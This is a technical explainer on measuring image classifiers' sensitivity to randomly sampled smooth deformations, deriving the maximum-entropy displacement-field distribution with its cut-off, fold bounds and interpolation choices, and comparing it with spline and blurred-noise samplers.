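# Testing image classifiers with randomly sampled smooth deformations

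## Image deformations and two ways to test invariance

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "terrier" or "the digit 7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical operations called layers. Training adjusts the layers' parameters using a large set of labelled pictures. A useful classifier gives the same label to pictures that differ only in ways that do not matter. Many of these differences are geometric, such as when the object sits a little further left, leans slightly, or has a longer nose than others of its kind. A classifier is *invariant* to such a change if the change does not affect its output.

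A tester can search for the small geometric change that most degrades a classifier's performance, or draw changes at random and measure their typical effect. The random method owes much of its present form to *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021), which defined a probability distribution over smooth deformations of an image and measured how networks respond to deformations drawn from it.

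### Images, displacement fields and outputs

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, but the mathematics is easier if one treats it as a function. Let s = (u, v) be a point in the unit square, with u the horizontal and v the vertical coordinate, each running from 0 to 1. Then x(s) is the brightness at that point. (A colour picture needs three such functions, and nothing else changes.) A deformation comes from a displacement field τ, a rule that gives, for each point, how far and in which direction the content there moves. The deformed image τx is

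[τx](s) = x(s − τ(s)).

Despite the minus sign, the content moves forward by τ, because each point s of the new picture takes its brightness from the point s − τ(s) of the old one. That point rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so software interpolates between neighbouring pixels.

The simplest field is a shift, τ(s) = (a, 0) at every point, which moves the whole picture sideways by a. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a common input size, a one-pixel shift means a = 1/224. A rotation by a small angle θ about the centre has τ(s) ≈ θ · (−(v − ½), u − ½). The displacement is zero at the centre and grows in proportion to the distance from it, so a two-degree rotation moves content at the middle of an edge by about four pixels. A local stretch around a point s₀ can take the form τ(s) = α(s − s₀) · exp(−|s − s₀|²/2w²). It enlarges the surroundings of s₀ by a factor of about 1/(1 − α) and leaves content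 much further than w from s₀ in place. Such a field could widen a dog's muzzle without changing its ears.

A shift and the stretch differ in their gradient ∇τ, which measures how fast the displacement changes from point to point. Under a shift, all points move alike, so ∇τ = 0. The gradient also determines whether the image folds over itself. Mallat (2016) explains in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* that a deformation multiplies the distance between two points by a factor between 1 − g and 1 + g, where g is the largest size of ∇τ anywhere in the image. If g is below 1, no two points land on the same spot and the deformation has a smooth inverse. Mathematicians call such a map a diffeomorphism. For the stretch above, g equals α.

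Shifting a finite image moves some content out of the frame on one side and leaves a gap on the other, where the formula depends on brightness values from outside the image. The experimenter has to supply these values by cropping both the original and shifted images from a larger photograph, filling the gap with black, or moving the lost pixels to the opposite side (a circular shift).

The network's output is f(x). For a classifier with ten classes, it is a list of ten scores, and the label is the class with the highest score. Invariance to τ means f(τx) = f(x). Sensitivity is how far f(τx) is from f(x), usually measured by the squared distance ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖². One could also count how often the label changes, but a tiny change in the scores can flip the label when two classes are nearly tied. For that reason, Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly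 to small image transformations?*, recorded both the rate of label changes and the average change in the probability of the top class. A tester may instead take f(x) to be the network's representation of the image, the numbers from a late layer, which other programs often reuse.

### The average test and the worst-case test

Given a way to score one deformation of one image, the two tests differ in a single operation. The average test takes a probability distribution p over displacement fields and computes

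average over images x and over τ drawn from p of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖².

The worst-case test takes a set S of permitted fields, for instance all smooth fields that move no point by more than one pixel, and computes

average over images x of the maximum, over τ in S, of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖².

The average test chooses deformations without regard to the classifier. In the worst-case test, an adversary who can see the classifier's response chooses a deformation for each image. If p draws only from S, the worst-case result is at least as large as the average one, and it can be far larger. Suppose that for every test image exactly one in a hundred permitted deformations changes the classifier's label, and that p gives them all equal weight. The correct failure rate is then 1% for the average test and 100% for the worst-case test.

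The average failure rate is a natural measure for handwriting. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (Bietti and Mairal, 2017) describes the same digit in different people's handwriting as one image up to small deformations. A postal service that reads postcodes by machine wants to know how many letters it will misdirect. The people addressing the letters are not trying to defeat the machine, so the expected failure rate is the right measure, provided that p resembles the way handwriting really varies. An average over random warps is of very little use to a website that screens uploaded pictures for forbidden material, if it is worried about someone who will keep warping a picture until one version gets past the filter.

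Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, ran both tests on the same networks, using shifts as the deformation. They resized pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out a 224 × 224 window, and moved the window. The table gives the percentage of pictures that kept their label. ResNet50 and ConvNext-L are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of the image. Open-CLIP and DINOv2 are large models trained on very large datasets. AFC is a convolutional network whose design guarantees that circular shifts leave its output unchanged.

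| Network | Random shift, size 1 | Worst shift, size 1 | Random shift, size 9 | Worst shift, size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 91.6 | 69.8 |
| ConvNext-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 85.7 |
| Open-CLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 84.2 |
| AFC | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 87.7 |

At a shift size of nine pixels, the five networks are within about six points of each other on the average test but spread over some 22 points on the worst-case test. The two tests differ even more for the representation. To decide whether a representation had changed in a way that mattered, Shifman and Weiss used it to look up the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and counted a failure if the shifted version led to a different picture. They report that a one-pixel shift can alter the representation in this sense for roughly 40% of images in open-CLIP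 and DINOv2, which is a worst-case figure. For a random one-pixel shift, they measured 18% for open-CLIP and 15% for DINOv2.

If a picture can be shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, there are only 25 possible positions, and a tester can try them all. Smooth deformations have too many degrees of freedom for an exhaustive test, so the tester has to search for the worst case and may miss it.

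### Why small deformations might explain image classification

Interest in deformations goes beyond quality control. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. The number of examples needed to cover a space evenly grows exponentially with its dimension, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Mallat observes that training sets in most applications grow roughly linearly with dimension, so learning a rule on so many numbers from examples should be hopeless. Yet networks do learn to classify pictures, so the true labelling must have some strong regularity that makes the problem much smaller than it looks.

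Bruna and Mallat proposed that the regularity lies largely in how classes respond to deformations, since small smooth ones usually leave an image's class unchanged. If so, the label of one image also applies to a very large family of warped versions of it, and a network that gives nearly the same output across that family has far less to learn. Mallat stresses that invariance to shifts alone would not help much. A shift has only two parameters, whereas a displacement field can move each region differently, so invariance to such fields constrains the labelling rule much more strongly. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrates the idea with a sketch of a dog. A few lines are enough to recognise it, so the features that matter occupy a small part of the frame, and the sketch still shows a dog if they move slightly.

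A smooth deformation can turn a handwritten one into a seven, so a classifier invariant to every deformation could not tell the two apart. Bruna and Mallat (2012) begin their argument in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* with this problem, and ask only that the output change by no more than a fixed multiple of the size of the deformation. How much an image can be deformed before its label changes also varies from picture to picture, and nobody knows the range in advance.

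Invariance to shifts does not imply this weaker property. For example, a program might keep only the strength of each spatial frequency in a picture (how much fine or coarse striping it contains) and discard all information about position. Circular shifts do not change its output. But enlarging the picture by 1% lowers every frequency by about 1%, which is a large absolute change for the finest detail. Bruna and Mallat show that a very slight deformation can therefore change the output a great deal.

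They also built a network that is stable to deformations, the scattering network, which uses fixed filters instead of learned ones. In 2012 it matched or beat the best existing results on handwritten digits, so a network can be both stable to deformations and good at classification. Because its filters are not learned, the scattering network cannot show whether ordinary networks acquire this stability in training, or whether they classify well because of it. Petrini and colleagues took the hypothesis to be that both are true.

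### The small-shift findings and the reply to them

The first systematic measurements seemed to contradict the hypothesis. Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained convolutional networks on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, shifting each picture by one pixel in two ways. In one test, they moved a cropping window diagonally by a pixel. In the other, they shrank the picture to about 100 pixels, placed it in a 224 × 224 black frame, and moved it by a pixel inside the frame. Depending on the network, the top label changed for 5% to 14% of pictures with the crop and 11% to 29% with the black frame. These rates measure average sensitivity, since Azulay and Weiss did not search for harmful shifts. People could not see the difference between the original and shifted pictures.

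Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, found that ResNet50 gave two random shifts of the same picture the same label 89.2% of the time, and the older AlexNet did so 78.2% of the time. He traced the inconsistency to the steps where a network thins out its grid of values. One common method keeps the larger value from each successive pair, so the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted one place to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Blurring the values before thinning them reduces the effect, and Zhang's strongest blur raised ResNet50's agreement to 91.3%.

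If moving an image by one pixel changes the label this often, it seems wrong to call networks stable to deformations in general. Petrini and colleagues replied that the experiments had not tested smooth deformations. Some of the transformations produced images with very different statistics from the training set, and others cropped the image. Cropping removes one strip of content and brings in another, which no displacement field on the square can do.

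Azulay and Weiss's own data support the point about statistics. When they sorted cropped pictures by resemblance to the training set, the rate of label changes was close to zero for the most typical pictures and close to 30% for the least typical. Shrinking a photograph into a black frame necessarily makes it atypical. But the atypical crops were ordinary photographs, such as one of a dog at a distance among other objects, and a classifier will be given many like them.

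The later figures for AFC allow a rough check of how much the new pixels at the border contribute to the effect of cropping. Moving a crop by one pixel along a row is equivalent to shifting the image circularly and then replacing one column of pixels. The circular shift cannot affect AFC's output, so any change must come from the replaced pixels. Shifman and Weiss found that a random one-pixel move of the crop changed the retrieved picture for about 3.5% of images with AFC, against 15% with DINOv2 and 24% with ResNet50. New content at the border can evidently change an output without any deformation. It probably accounts for the smaller part of the effect in ordinary networks, but the evidence is weak because the networks differ so much.

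The mechanism behind the failures does not depend on cropping either. Azulay and Weiss point out that under a smooth deformation each local feature moves by its own amount, and a grid too coarse to follow one common shift will not follow many different ones. So the reply rules out the small-shift results as direct evidence against the hypothesis, but there is still good reason to suspect that smooth deformations change outputs too. Testing this requires a measurement with actual smooth deformations. Petrini and colleagues made one by drawing displacement fields from a maximum-entropy distribution and holding τ at zero along the edge of the picture, so that no content enters or leaves the frame.

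## The maximum-entropy distribution over smooth deformations

There are infinitely many ways to draw a displacement field at random, and a classifier that handles one kind of random field may fail on another. Petrini and colleagues chose a distribution using the maximum-entropy principle from statistical physics. They fixed the average strength of the deformations and made the distribution as spread out as possible in every other respect. This distribution is easy to sample because each component of the displacement field is a sum of sine waves with independent random amplitudes.

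### The strength of a deformation

Strength here means how unevenly a field moves the image, not how far. Let τ_u and τ_v be the horizontal and vertical components of the displacement. The squared norm of the field is

‖∇τ‖² = ∫ (|∇τ_u|² + |∇τ_v|²) du dv,

with the integral running over the unit square. A shift of the whole picture therefore has norm zero, however large it is. Since the norm adds up the gradient over the whole picture, a field with a small norm can still have a steep gradient at one spot, so a limit on the norm does not by itself rule out folds.

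Because τ is zero along the edges of the picture, each of its components can be written as a sum of products of sines:

τ_u(u, v) = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv), with i, j = 1, 2, 3, …

Each term, or mode, is zero at the edges, so the sum is too. The index i is the number of half-waves across the picture, and j is the number down it. In mode (1, 1), the whole interior moves in the same direction and the centre moves furthest. Mode (8, 8) divides the picture into a chequerboard of 64 patches, and neighbouring patches move in opposite directions. The vertical component τ_v has the same form with its own coefficients, D_ij. Drawing a random field therefore only requires drawing the coefficients.

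The norm takes a simple form in these coefficients. Differentiating a mode with respect to u multiplies it by iπ and turns one sine into a cosine. The square of the result averages ¼ over the picture, and the products of different modes integrate to zero. Adding the derivatives with respect to v gives

‖∇τ‖² = (π²/4) Σ (i² + j²)(C_ij² + D_ij²).

Fine waves add more to the norm than coarse waves with the same coefficient. For example, a coefficient in the mode (8, 8), where i² + j² = 128, adds 64 times as much as one of the same size in the mode (1, 1), where i² + j² = 2.

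Pinning the edges rules out shifts and rotations of the whole frame. A classifier's predictions could therefore stay the same under every deformation in this distribution and still change when the camera is tilted.

### Maximising the entropy

The entropy of a probability density p over the coefficients is H = −∫ p ln p, which increases as p spreads over more kinds of field. Without a constraint, H has no maximum, because allowing stronger deformations can always spread p further. Petrini and colleagues therefore fix the mean of ‖∇τ‖² and look for the density with the highest entropy under that constraint.

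The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a constant λ that sets the price of violating the constraint. At the maximum, a small change in p must leave H − λ⟨‖∇τ‖²⟩ unchanged to first order, where the angle brackets denote the mean and the total probability stays at 1. This requires −ln p − λ‖∇τ‖² to be the same for all fields, so p is proportional to exp(−λ‖∇τ‖²). Writing λ as 2/(π²T) and inserting the sum over modes gives

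p ∝ exp[ −(1/2T) Σ (i² + j²)(C_ij² + D_ij²) ].

The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor for each coefficient. The coefficients are therefore independent, and each factor is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance

⟨C_ij²⟩ = ⟨D_ij²⟩ = T/(i² + j²).

The variance of each coefficient falls with frequency exactly as fast as its weight in the norm rises, so every coefficient contributes the same average amount to the norm, (π²/4)T. In physics, this result is the equipartition theorem, by which each independent vibration of a body at thermal equilibrium has the same average energy. Here the norm corresponds to energy and T to temperature.

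The temperature T fixes the average energy, but the energy of a single draw can vary. With N modes per component, the standard deviation of ‖∇τ‖² between draws is 1/√N of its mean, or about 8% for 162 modes and 50% for four. With a low cut-off, two draws at the same temperature can therefore differ considerably in strength, so a test needs many draws to get a stable average.

The density p depends on a field only through its norm, so two fields with the same norm are equally likely. The draws are "typical" in the sense that they look like most fields of the same norm. The distribution does not favor, say, moving the left half of the picture more than the right. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) states the maximum-entropy principle for image transformations in general, as choosing the least biased distribution that the constraints allow. It also uses the sine formula for the deformations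 in its training method, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its training pictures.

Maximum entropy removes arbitrary preferences only after someone has chosen a norm, and that choice largely determines how smooth the sampled fields are. If one measured strength by the mean squared displacement, ∫|τ|² du dv, instead of by the gradient, all modes of equal amplitude would contribute equally, all coefficients would have equal variance, and the field would be far rougher. If one used second derivatives, which measure bending, each mode would have weight (i² + j²)² and its variance would fall as 1/(i² + j²)². The variance of the mode (8, 8) relative to (1, 1) is 1 under the displacement norm, 1/64 under the gradient norm and 1/4,096 under the bending norm. Sheffield's *Gaussian free fields for mathematicians* arranges norms of this kind in a continuous family, which includes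 intermediate cases. One could also add a penalty for changes of area, as the elastic energy of a rubber sheet does, and the draws would then contain fewer local swellings.

It makes sense to prefer the gradient because it determines how much a deformation stretches the picture and whether the picture folds. But the derivation does not show that noses, handwriting or poses vary in this way. Petrini and colleagues consider it an advantage that their deformations do not depend on the data, and it is an advantage for comparing networks. It also means that the average response to these deformations does not estimate the average response to natural variation.

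Modas and colleagues also departed from the formula for random colour changes, which they built from a similar sine series. They note that the same derivation applies, but reducing the variance at high frequencies made the colour changes almost imperceptible, so they gave all the coefficients the same variance. They judged the strength of each kind of change by eye, looking for the most distortion that still left the content recognisable.

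### Why the field needs a cut-off

Because every mode contributes equally to the norm, the total depends on how many modes there are. With N modes in each component,

⟨‖∇τ‖²⟩ = (π²/2) N T.

On a grid of n × n pixels, i and j can each run from 1 to n, so N = n² and the mean norm is (π²/2)n²T. Most of these modes are very fine. A picture 32 pixels wide has 1,024 modes per component, and only four of them satisfy i² + j² ≤ 9. Those four broad modes, which bend the picture as one would expect of a smooth deformation, account for 0.4% of the mean norm. Nearly all the rest comes from jitter that moves nearby pixels in different directions.

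Petrini and colleagues remove the jitter by keeping only the modes with i² + j² ≤ c². The pairs (i, j) that remain fill a quarter of a disc of radius c, whose area is πc²/4. For large c this is close to the number of modes, and the mean norm becomes

⟨‖∇τ‖²⟩ ≈ (π³/8) c² T.

The cut-off is a second constraint, which does not follow from the entropy argument with the norm alone. It is what makes the deformations smooth. Without it, the distribution would not have a sensible limit as the image resolution increased.

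The theory of random surfaces explains why. Mathematicians and physicists have long studied a random function called the Gaussian free field, which Sheffield describes as the analogue of Brownian motion (the path of a randomly jostled particle) with the time line replaced by a space of two or more dimensions. To construct it, one takes functions that are mutually orthogonal and of unit length when length is measured by the gradient norm, multiplies each by an independent Gaussian number of variance 1, and adds them up. On the unit square with fixed edges, suitable functions are

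2 sin(iπu) sin(jπv) / (π√(i² + j²)).

Comparing this with the variances above shows that each component of τ, without a cut-off, is (π/2)√T times a Gaussian free field.

In two dimensions, the infinite sum does not define an ordinary function. Sheffield points out that its gradient norm must be infinite, since infinitely many independent terms contribute equally, and that even its mean square should be infinite. *What is a random surface?* (2022) adds that the sum almost surely fails to converge point by point. A theorem in *Gaussian free field and Liouville quantum gravity* (2024) shows that it does converge in a weaker sense, to an object that has averages over regions but no values at single points. A displacement field needs such values, because they determine where the software moves each pixel.

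The divergence is slow, however. *Multifractality and Freezing Phenomena in Random Energy Landscapes* (2009) gives the covariance of the field at two points a distance r apart. Well inside the domain, it behaves like −(1/2π) ln r, which grows without limit as the points approach each other. A cut-off smooths the field over distances of about 1/c, so the variance at a single point is finite, at roughly (1/2π) ln c. Multiplying by (π²/4)T and adding the two components gives a mean squared displacement of (π/4)T ln c.

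This is why T and c have fairly separate effects. By these formulas, raising the cut-off from 3 to 30 at a fixed temperature multiplies the squared displacement by about 3 and the squared gradient by 100, so the image content moves only somewhat further while the field becomes much more jagged.

### Displacement in pixels

The temperature has no obvious visual meaning, so Petrini and colleagues also describe deformations by the displacement size δ, in pixels. Their appendix defines δ² as the squared displacement averaged over the picture and over draws. Each product sin²(iπu) sin²(jπv) averages ¼, and there are two components, so

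δ² = (n²T/2) Σ 1/(i² + j²),

where the sum runs over the modes within the cut-off. Replacing the sum by an integral over the quarter-disc from radius 1 to radius c gives

δ² ≈ (π/4) n² T ln c,

in agreement with the free-field argument.

The main text of the same paper defines δ differently, as the root-mean-square displacement at the centre of the image. There sin(iπ/2) is 0 for even i and ±1 for odd i, so only the modes with both i and j odd contribute, and

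δ²(centre) = 2n²T Σ 1/(i² + j²), over odd i and j only.

About a quarter of all modes have both numbers odd, and each of these counts four times as much at the centre as it does on average over the image. The two definitions therefore lead to the same formula for large c. They differ for small c, because the edges restrict the movement of nearby content but not of the centre. This matters in practice, since Petrini and colleagues often used a cut-off of c = 3.

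### Folds

A fold occurs when two points in the deformed image take their brightness from the same point in the original, so that part of the original appears twice. In strongly deformed images, one object can break into several pieces.

To find out when this happens, imagine a very short line through a point s of the new picture, pointing in the direction e. Traced back to the original, it points in the direction

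e′ = e − (e·∇)τ.

If e′ is zero for some direction e, the line has collapsed to a point and the deformation has no smooth inverse there. Petrini and colleagues require the slightly stronger condition that e·e′ > 0 at every point and for every direction, so tracing a line back always turns it by less than 90 degrees. This prevents folds, because as a point moves along a straight line in the new picture, the corresponding point in the original always advances in that direction and cannot return to where it started.

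Taking the worst direction at each point turns the condition into a single number, Ξ, which must stay below 1:

Ξ = ½ [ √((∂_uτ_u − ∂_vτ_v)² + (∂_uτ_v + ∂_vτ_u)²) + ∂_uτ_u + ∂_vτ_v ].

(The paper gives the last two terms a minus sign, which is inconsistent with its formula for e′. The error does not affect the bound on T below, because τ and −τ are equally likely.) For the local stretch by 1/(1 − α) in the previous section, Ξ equals α at the centre of the stretch. A purely rotating motion has Ξ = 0 however steep its gradient, so the test is more permissive than Mallat's condition that the size of ∇τ stay below 1 everywhere.

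A single bad point is enough to spoil a draw, so the relevant quantity is the largest Ξ in the picture. Petrini and colleagues measured it on simulated fields and found that its median is close to (c/2)√(π³T ln c). The factor c√T is the typical size of the gradient. The additional √(ln c) is what one would expect from taking a maximum, since a field with a higher cut-off has more nearly independent patches, and the largest of many Gaussian numbers grows slowly with how many there are. Setting the median to 1 gives the bound

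T < 4/(π³c² ln c).

At the bound, about half of the draws pass the test. Well below it, almost all do, but a Gaussian distribution never entirely excludes large values, so a fold is possible at any temperature. The entropy argument therefore gives a distribution over displacement fields, nearly all of which are diffeomorphisms at low temperature.

### Visible deformations without folds

A deformation that moves content by a small fraction of a pixel has hardly any visible effect. Petrini and colleagues therefore also ask for δ ≥ ½, which by the large-c formula means

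T > 1/(πn² ln c).

The usable temperatures lie between this limit and the folding bound. The two conditions are easier to compare in terms of δ. Inserting the folding bound into the formula for δ² makes ln c cancel, and the usable range becomes

½ < δ < n/(πc).

The finest horizontal or vertical wave in the field has a wavelength of about 2n/c pixels. The upper limit on displacement is this wavelength divided by 2π, or about a sixth of it, and folds become common once the content moves that far. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the limit is about 7 pixels at c = 10 and about 2.4 pixels at c = 30. Without the cut-off, c would be about n and the limit would be about 0.3 pixels, whatever the size of the picture.

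The two temperature bounds meet at c = 2n/π, which is about 20 for a picture 32 pixels wide and about 143 for one 224 pixels wide. This makes some published settings hard to interpret. Modas and colleagues report cut-offs of 100 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, and 500 for ImageNet, and say that they draw the strength at random between the two bounds. If those cut-offs were values of c, the lower bound would be above the upper one. They would make sense as values of c², which would put c at 10 and about 22, but the paper does not define them that way. It is safer to compute both bounds before reusing such settings.

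### Interpolating between pixels

Petrini and colleagues compare two ways of finding the brightness at a point s − τ(s) that falls between pixels.

Bilinear interpolation uses the four surrounding pixels. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from the left pair to the right pair and a fraction b of the way from the near row to the far row, its brightness is

(1 − a)(1 − b)·x₀₀ + a(1 − b)·x₁₀ + (1 − a)b·x₀₁ + ab·x₁₁.

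The nearest pixel has the greatest weight, and a point exactly on a pixel copies that pixel unchanged.

Gaussian interpolation averages over the whole grid, with weights proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance from the point to each pixel. Petrini and colleagues set σ to 0.4715 pixels, so that effectively four pixels contribute when the point is midway between four pixels, as in the bilinear method. Gaussian interpolation blurs the picture even when nothing moves, because a point lying exactly on a pixel takes only about 68% of its brightness from that pixel and about 7% from each of its four nearest neighbours. To avoid mistaking this blur for an effect of the deformation, they compare the network's output for the deformed picture with its output for an undeformed but equally blurred one.

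The choice of interpolation method can matter a lot when the shift is small. For example, when a row of black pixels with one white pixel of brightness 1 is shifted 0.1 pixels to the right, bilinear interpolation lowers the white pixel to 0.9 and raises its right neighbour to 0.1. Gaussian interpolation blurs the row first. Relative to that blurred row, the shift lowers the central pixel by 0.015, raises the right neighbour by 0.047 and lowers the left neighbour by 0.033. The sum of the squared changes is nearly six times as large with the bilinear method, and the pattern of changes is different. For a shift of one whole pixel, both methods move the bright spot to the next position, and the bilinear sum is less than twice the Gaussian one.

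For a very small displacement, the change in the picture depends on the slope of the brightness between pixels, which comes from the interpolation method. Once the content moves by a pixel or more, the recorded brightness of other pixels determines most of the change. Petrini and colleagues saw this when they measured relative sensitivity (the network's response to deformations divided by its response to noise). The curves for the two interpolation methods differed at small δ and came together when δ was about 1. Sensitivity defined for infinitely small deformations would therefore describe the interpolation as much as the network, although the definition would be mathematically neater. They used δ = 1 as their standard setting, with bilinear interpolation unless they stated otherwise.

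### The sampling procedure

The following steps produce one deformed picture. They use the definition of δ as an average over the picture.

1. Choose the cut-off c and the displacement size δ for a picture of n × n pixels. List all pairs of positive whole numbers (i, j) with i² + j² ≤ c².
2. Compute S, the sum of 1/(i² + j²) over the list, and set T = 2δ²/(n²S).
3. Check that T is well below 4/(π³c² ln c). If it is not, reduce δ or c.
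4. For each pair, draw two independent Gaussian numbers, C_ij and D_ij, with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²).
5. At each pixel position (u, v), compute τ_u = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv) and τ_v = Σ D_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv). Multiply by n to convert to pixels.
6. If folds must be excluded, compute Ξ at every pixel and start again from step 4 when the largest value is 1 or more.
7. Fill each pixel s of the new picture with the interpolated brightness of the original at s − τ(s). Use the same field for all three colour channels.

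Step 6 is optional and rarely rejects a draw at low temperatures. At temperatures near the bound, it rejects about half of the draws, and the remaining fields no longer follow the Gaussian distribution exactly because the steepest ones are missing. Modas and colleagues write s + τ(s) instead of s − τ(s) in the last step, which doesn't change the statistics because τ and −τ are equally likely.

### An example with a 32-pixel picture

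Take n = 32, c = 3 and δ = 1. The pairs with i² + j² ≤ 9 are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), so each component has four modes. The pair (1, 3) just misses, with a sum of 10. The sum in step 2 is

S = 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/8 = 1.025,

and the temperature is T = 2/(1,024 × 1.025) ≈ 0.0019.

The large-c formula would give T = 4/(π × 1,024 × ln 3) ≈ 0.0011, which is about 40% too low. If δ refers to the centre of the image, only the mode (1, 1) contributes, so δ² = n²T and T = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.00098. The three readings of "δ = 1" therefore give temperatures that differ by up to a factor of two. A field set to move the centre by one pixel moves the content by only 0.72 pixels on average across the image.

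The next table repeats the calculation for the three cut-offs that Petrini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The three columns for T use the exact average over the picture, the exact value at the centre and the large-c formula, all with δ = 1.

| c | Modes per component | T, average | T, centre | T, formula | Folding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.0019 | 0.00098 | 0.0011 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.0011 | 0.00065 | 0.00077 | 0.0032 |
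| 15 | 162 | 0.00059 | 0.00040 | 0.00046 | 0.00021 |

At c = 3, the temperature is at most about a seventh of the folding bound, and folds should be rare. At c = 15, it exceeds the bound under every interpretation, so most draws should fail the test somewhere in the picture. Some of these may still have no folds, because the test is stricter than necessary. But results for 32-pixel pictures at c = 15 and δ = 1 probably mix smooth deformations with torn ones. The comparison of network architectures on which Petrini and colleagues mainly rely used c = 3 and does not have this problem. The gap between the two definitions of δ also closes slowly as c increases, and at c = 15 the centre still moves about 20% further than the average.

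To complete the example at c = 3, we draw the horizontal coefficients with T = 0.0019. The standard deviations in the table are √(T/(i² + j²)), multiplied by 32 to convert them to pixels. Each random number comes from a Gaussian with variance 1.

| Mode (i, j) | Standard deviation, pixels | Random number | Coefficient, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| (1, 2) | 0.62 | −1.2 | −0.75 |
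| (2, 1) | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| (2, 2) | 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

At the point u = ¼, v = ½, the modes with j = 2 vanish, and the horizontal displacement is 0.49 × sin(π/4) + 0.50 × sin(π/2) ≈ 0.85 pixels to the right. At u = ¾ on the same row, the second term changes sign, so the content moves 0.15 pixels to the left. The two points started 16 pixels apart and end up 15 apart, so this draw squeezes the middle of the picture by about 6%.

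Four more random numbers determine the vertical displacement. Suppose it is 0.22 pixels at the first point. The new pixel there has the brightness of the original image 0.85 pixels to the left and 0.22 pixels away vertically. Bilinear interpolation calculates this brightness as a weighted average of four pixels, in which the left neighbour has a weight of 0.85 × 0.78, or about 66%.

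## Other ways to generate random smooth deformations

The maximum-entropy distribution comes from a constraint on the average gradient. Most other samplers start with a practical recipe, which determines how smooth the fields are, what happens at the edge of the picture and whether the picture can fold. Researchers have drawn smooth fields from random control points, blurred noise, waves applied in small steps, random velocities, and deformations learned from real pictures.

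### Control points and thin-plate splines

In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018), Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues used random deformations to compare the layers of convolutional networks. They placed an evenly spaced grid of control points on the image, moved each point at random, and fitted a smooth surface through the moves to get the displacement everywhere else. For ImageNet, they used 5 × 5 points and moved each by up to 10 pixels in each direction, with all distances equally likely. For CIFAR-10, they used 3 × 3 points and up to 2 pixels.

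The surface is a thin-plate spline, which takes its name from a thin metal sheet pinned at given heights. Of all surfaces through the given values, it has the least bending, measured by the integral of the squared second derivatives. The horizontal displacement has the form

τ_u(s) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σ w_k r_k² ln r_k,

where r_k is the distance from s to the k-th control point. The software finds the coefficients by solving a set of linear equations, 28 of them for 25 control points, and does the same for the vertical displacement. It then fills in the brightness by bilinear interpolation.

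The second derivatives of the first three terms are zero, so a shift, rotation or uniform stretch of the whole picture involves no bending. If the control points move in one of these ways, the spline reproduces the movement exactly. Ruderman and colleagues chose the method partly because it covers such a broad range of deformations. The maximum-entropy fields exclude these whole-picture movements because their edges are fixed.

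But when the edges are free to move, content can cross the frame. The mean of 25 independent moves has a standard deviation of about 1.2 pixels in each direction, so most draws also shift the whole picture. Some of the network's response may come from new content at the border.

Petrini and colleagues describe these fields as low-pass, meaning they contain only broad waves. In the finest pattern the grid can hold, neighbouring points move in opposite directions. If the outermost points lie on the border, a 3 × 3 grid allows two half-waves across the picture, the same as the finest mode at c = 3. The deformations are stronger, with a root-mean-square control-point displacement of 1.6 pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with the 1 pixel that Petrini and colleagues took as standard.

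The procedure does not rule out folds. Ruderman and colleagues define their class of deformations by a limit on the gradient, but the sampler limits only how far each control point moves. With the outer points on the border, neighbouring points on ImageNet are about 56 pixels apart and can move at most 20 pixels closer together. The average compression between them is therefore at most 36%, so folds should be rare. A finer grid with the same 10-pixel limit would make folds more likely.

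### Blurred noise

A second method gives every pixel its own random displacement and then blurs the displacements. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt introduced the best-known version in 2003, to make extra training pictures of handwriting. Hendrycks and Dietterich included an elastic distortion of this kind in ImageNet-C (2019), a collection of corrupted ImageNet pictures for testing classifiers.

The basic sampler draws a horizontal and a vertical number for each pixel, uniformly between −1 and 1. It blurs each of the two grids with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ pixels and multiplies the result by a constant α. Blurring averages many independent numbers that mostly cancel, so the displacement shrinks as σ grows. Away from the edges, and for σ well above one pixel, the displacement size is

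δ = α/(√(6π) σ) ≈ 0.23 α/σ.

With σ = 4, a displacement size of one pixel requires α ≈ 17. Raising σ while keeping α fixed makes the deformations both smoother and smaller, so comparing results at the two settings doesn't separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of size.

The blur also determines the risk of folds. The slope of the displacement in any one direction has a standard deviation of δ/(2σ), and a fold requires a slope of about 1. That slope is eight standard deviations from zero when δ = 1 and σ = 4, but only two when δ = σ, in which case a picture with many independent patches will almost certainly contain a fold.

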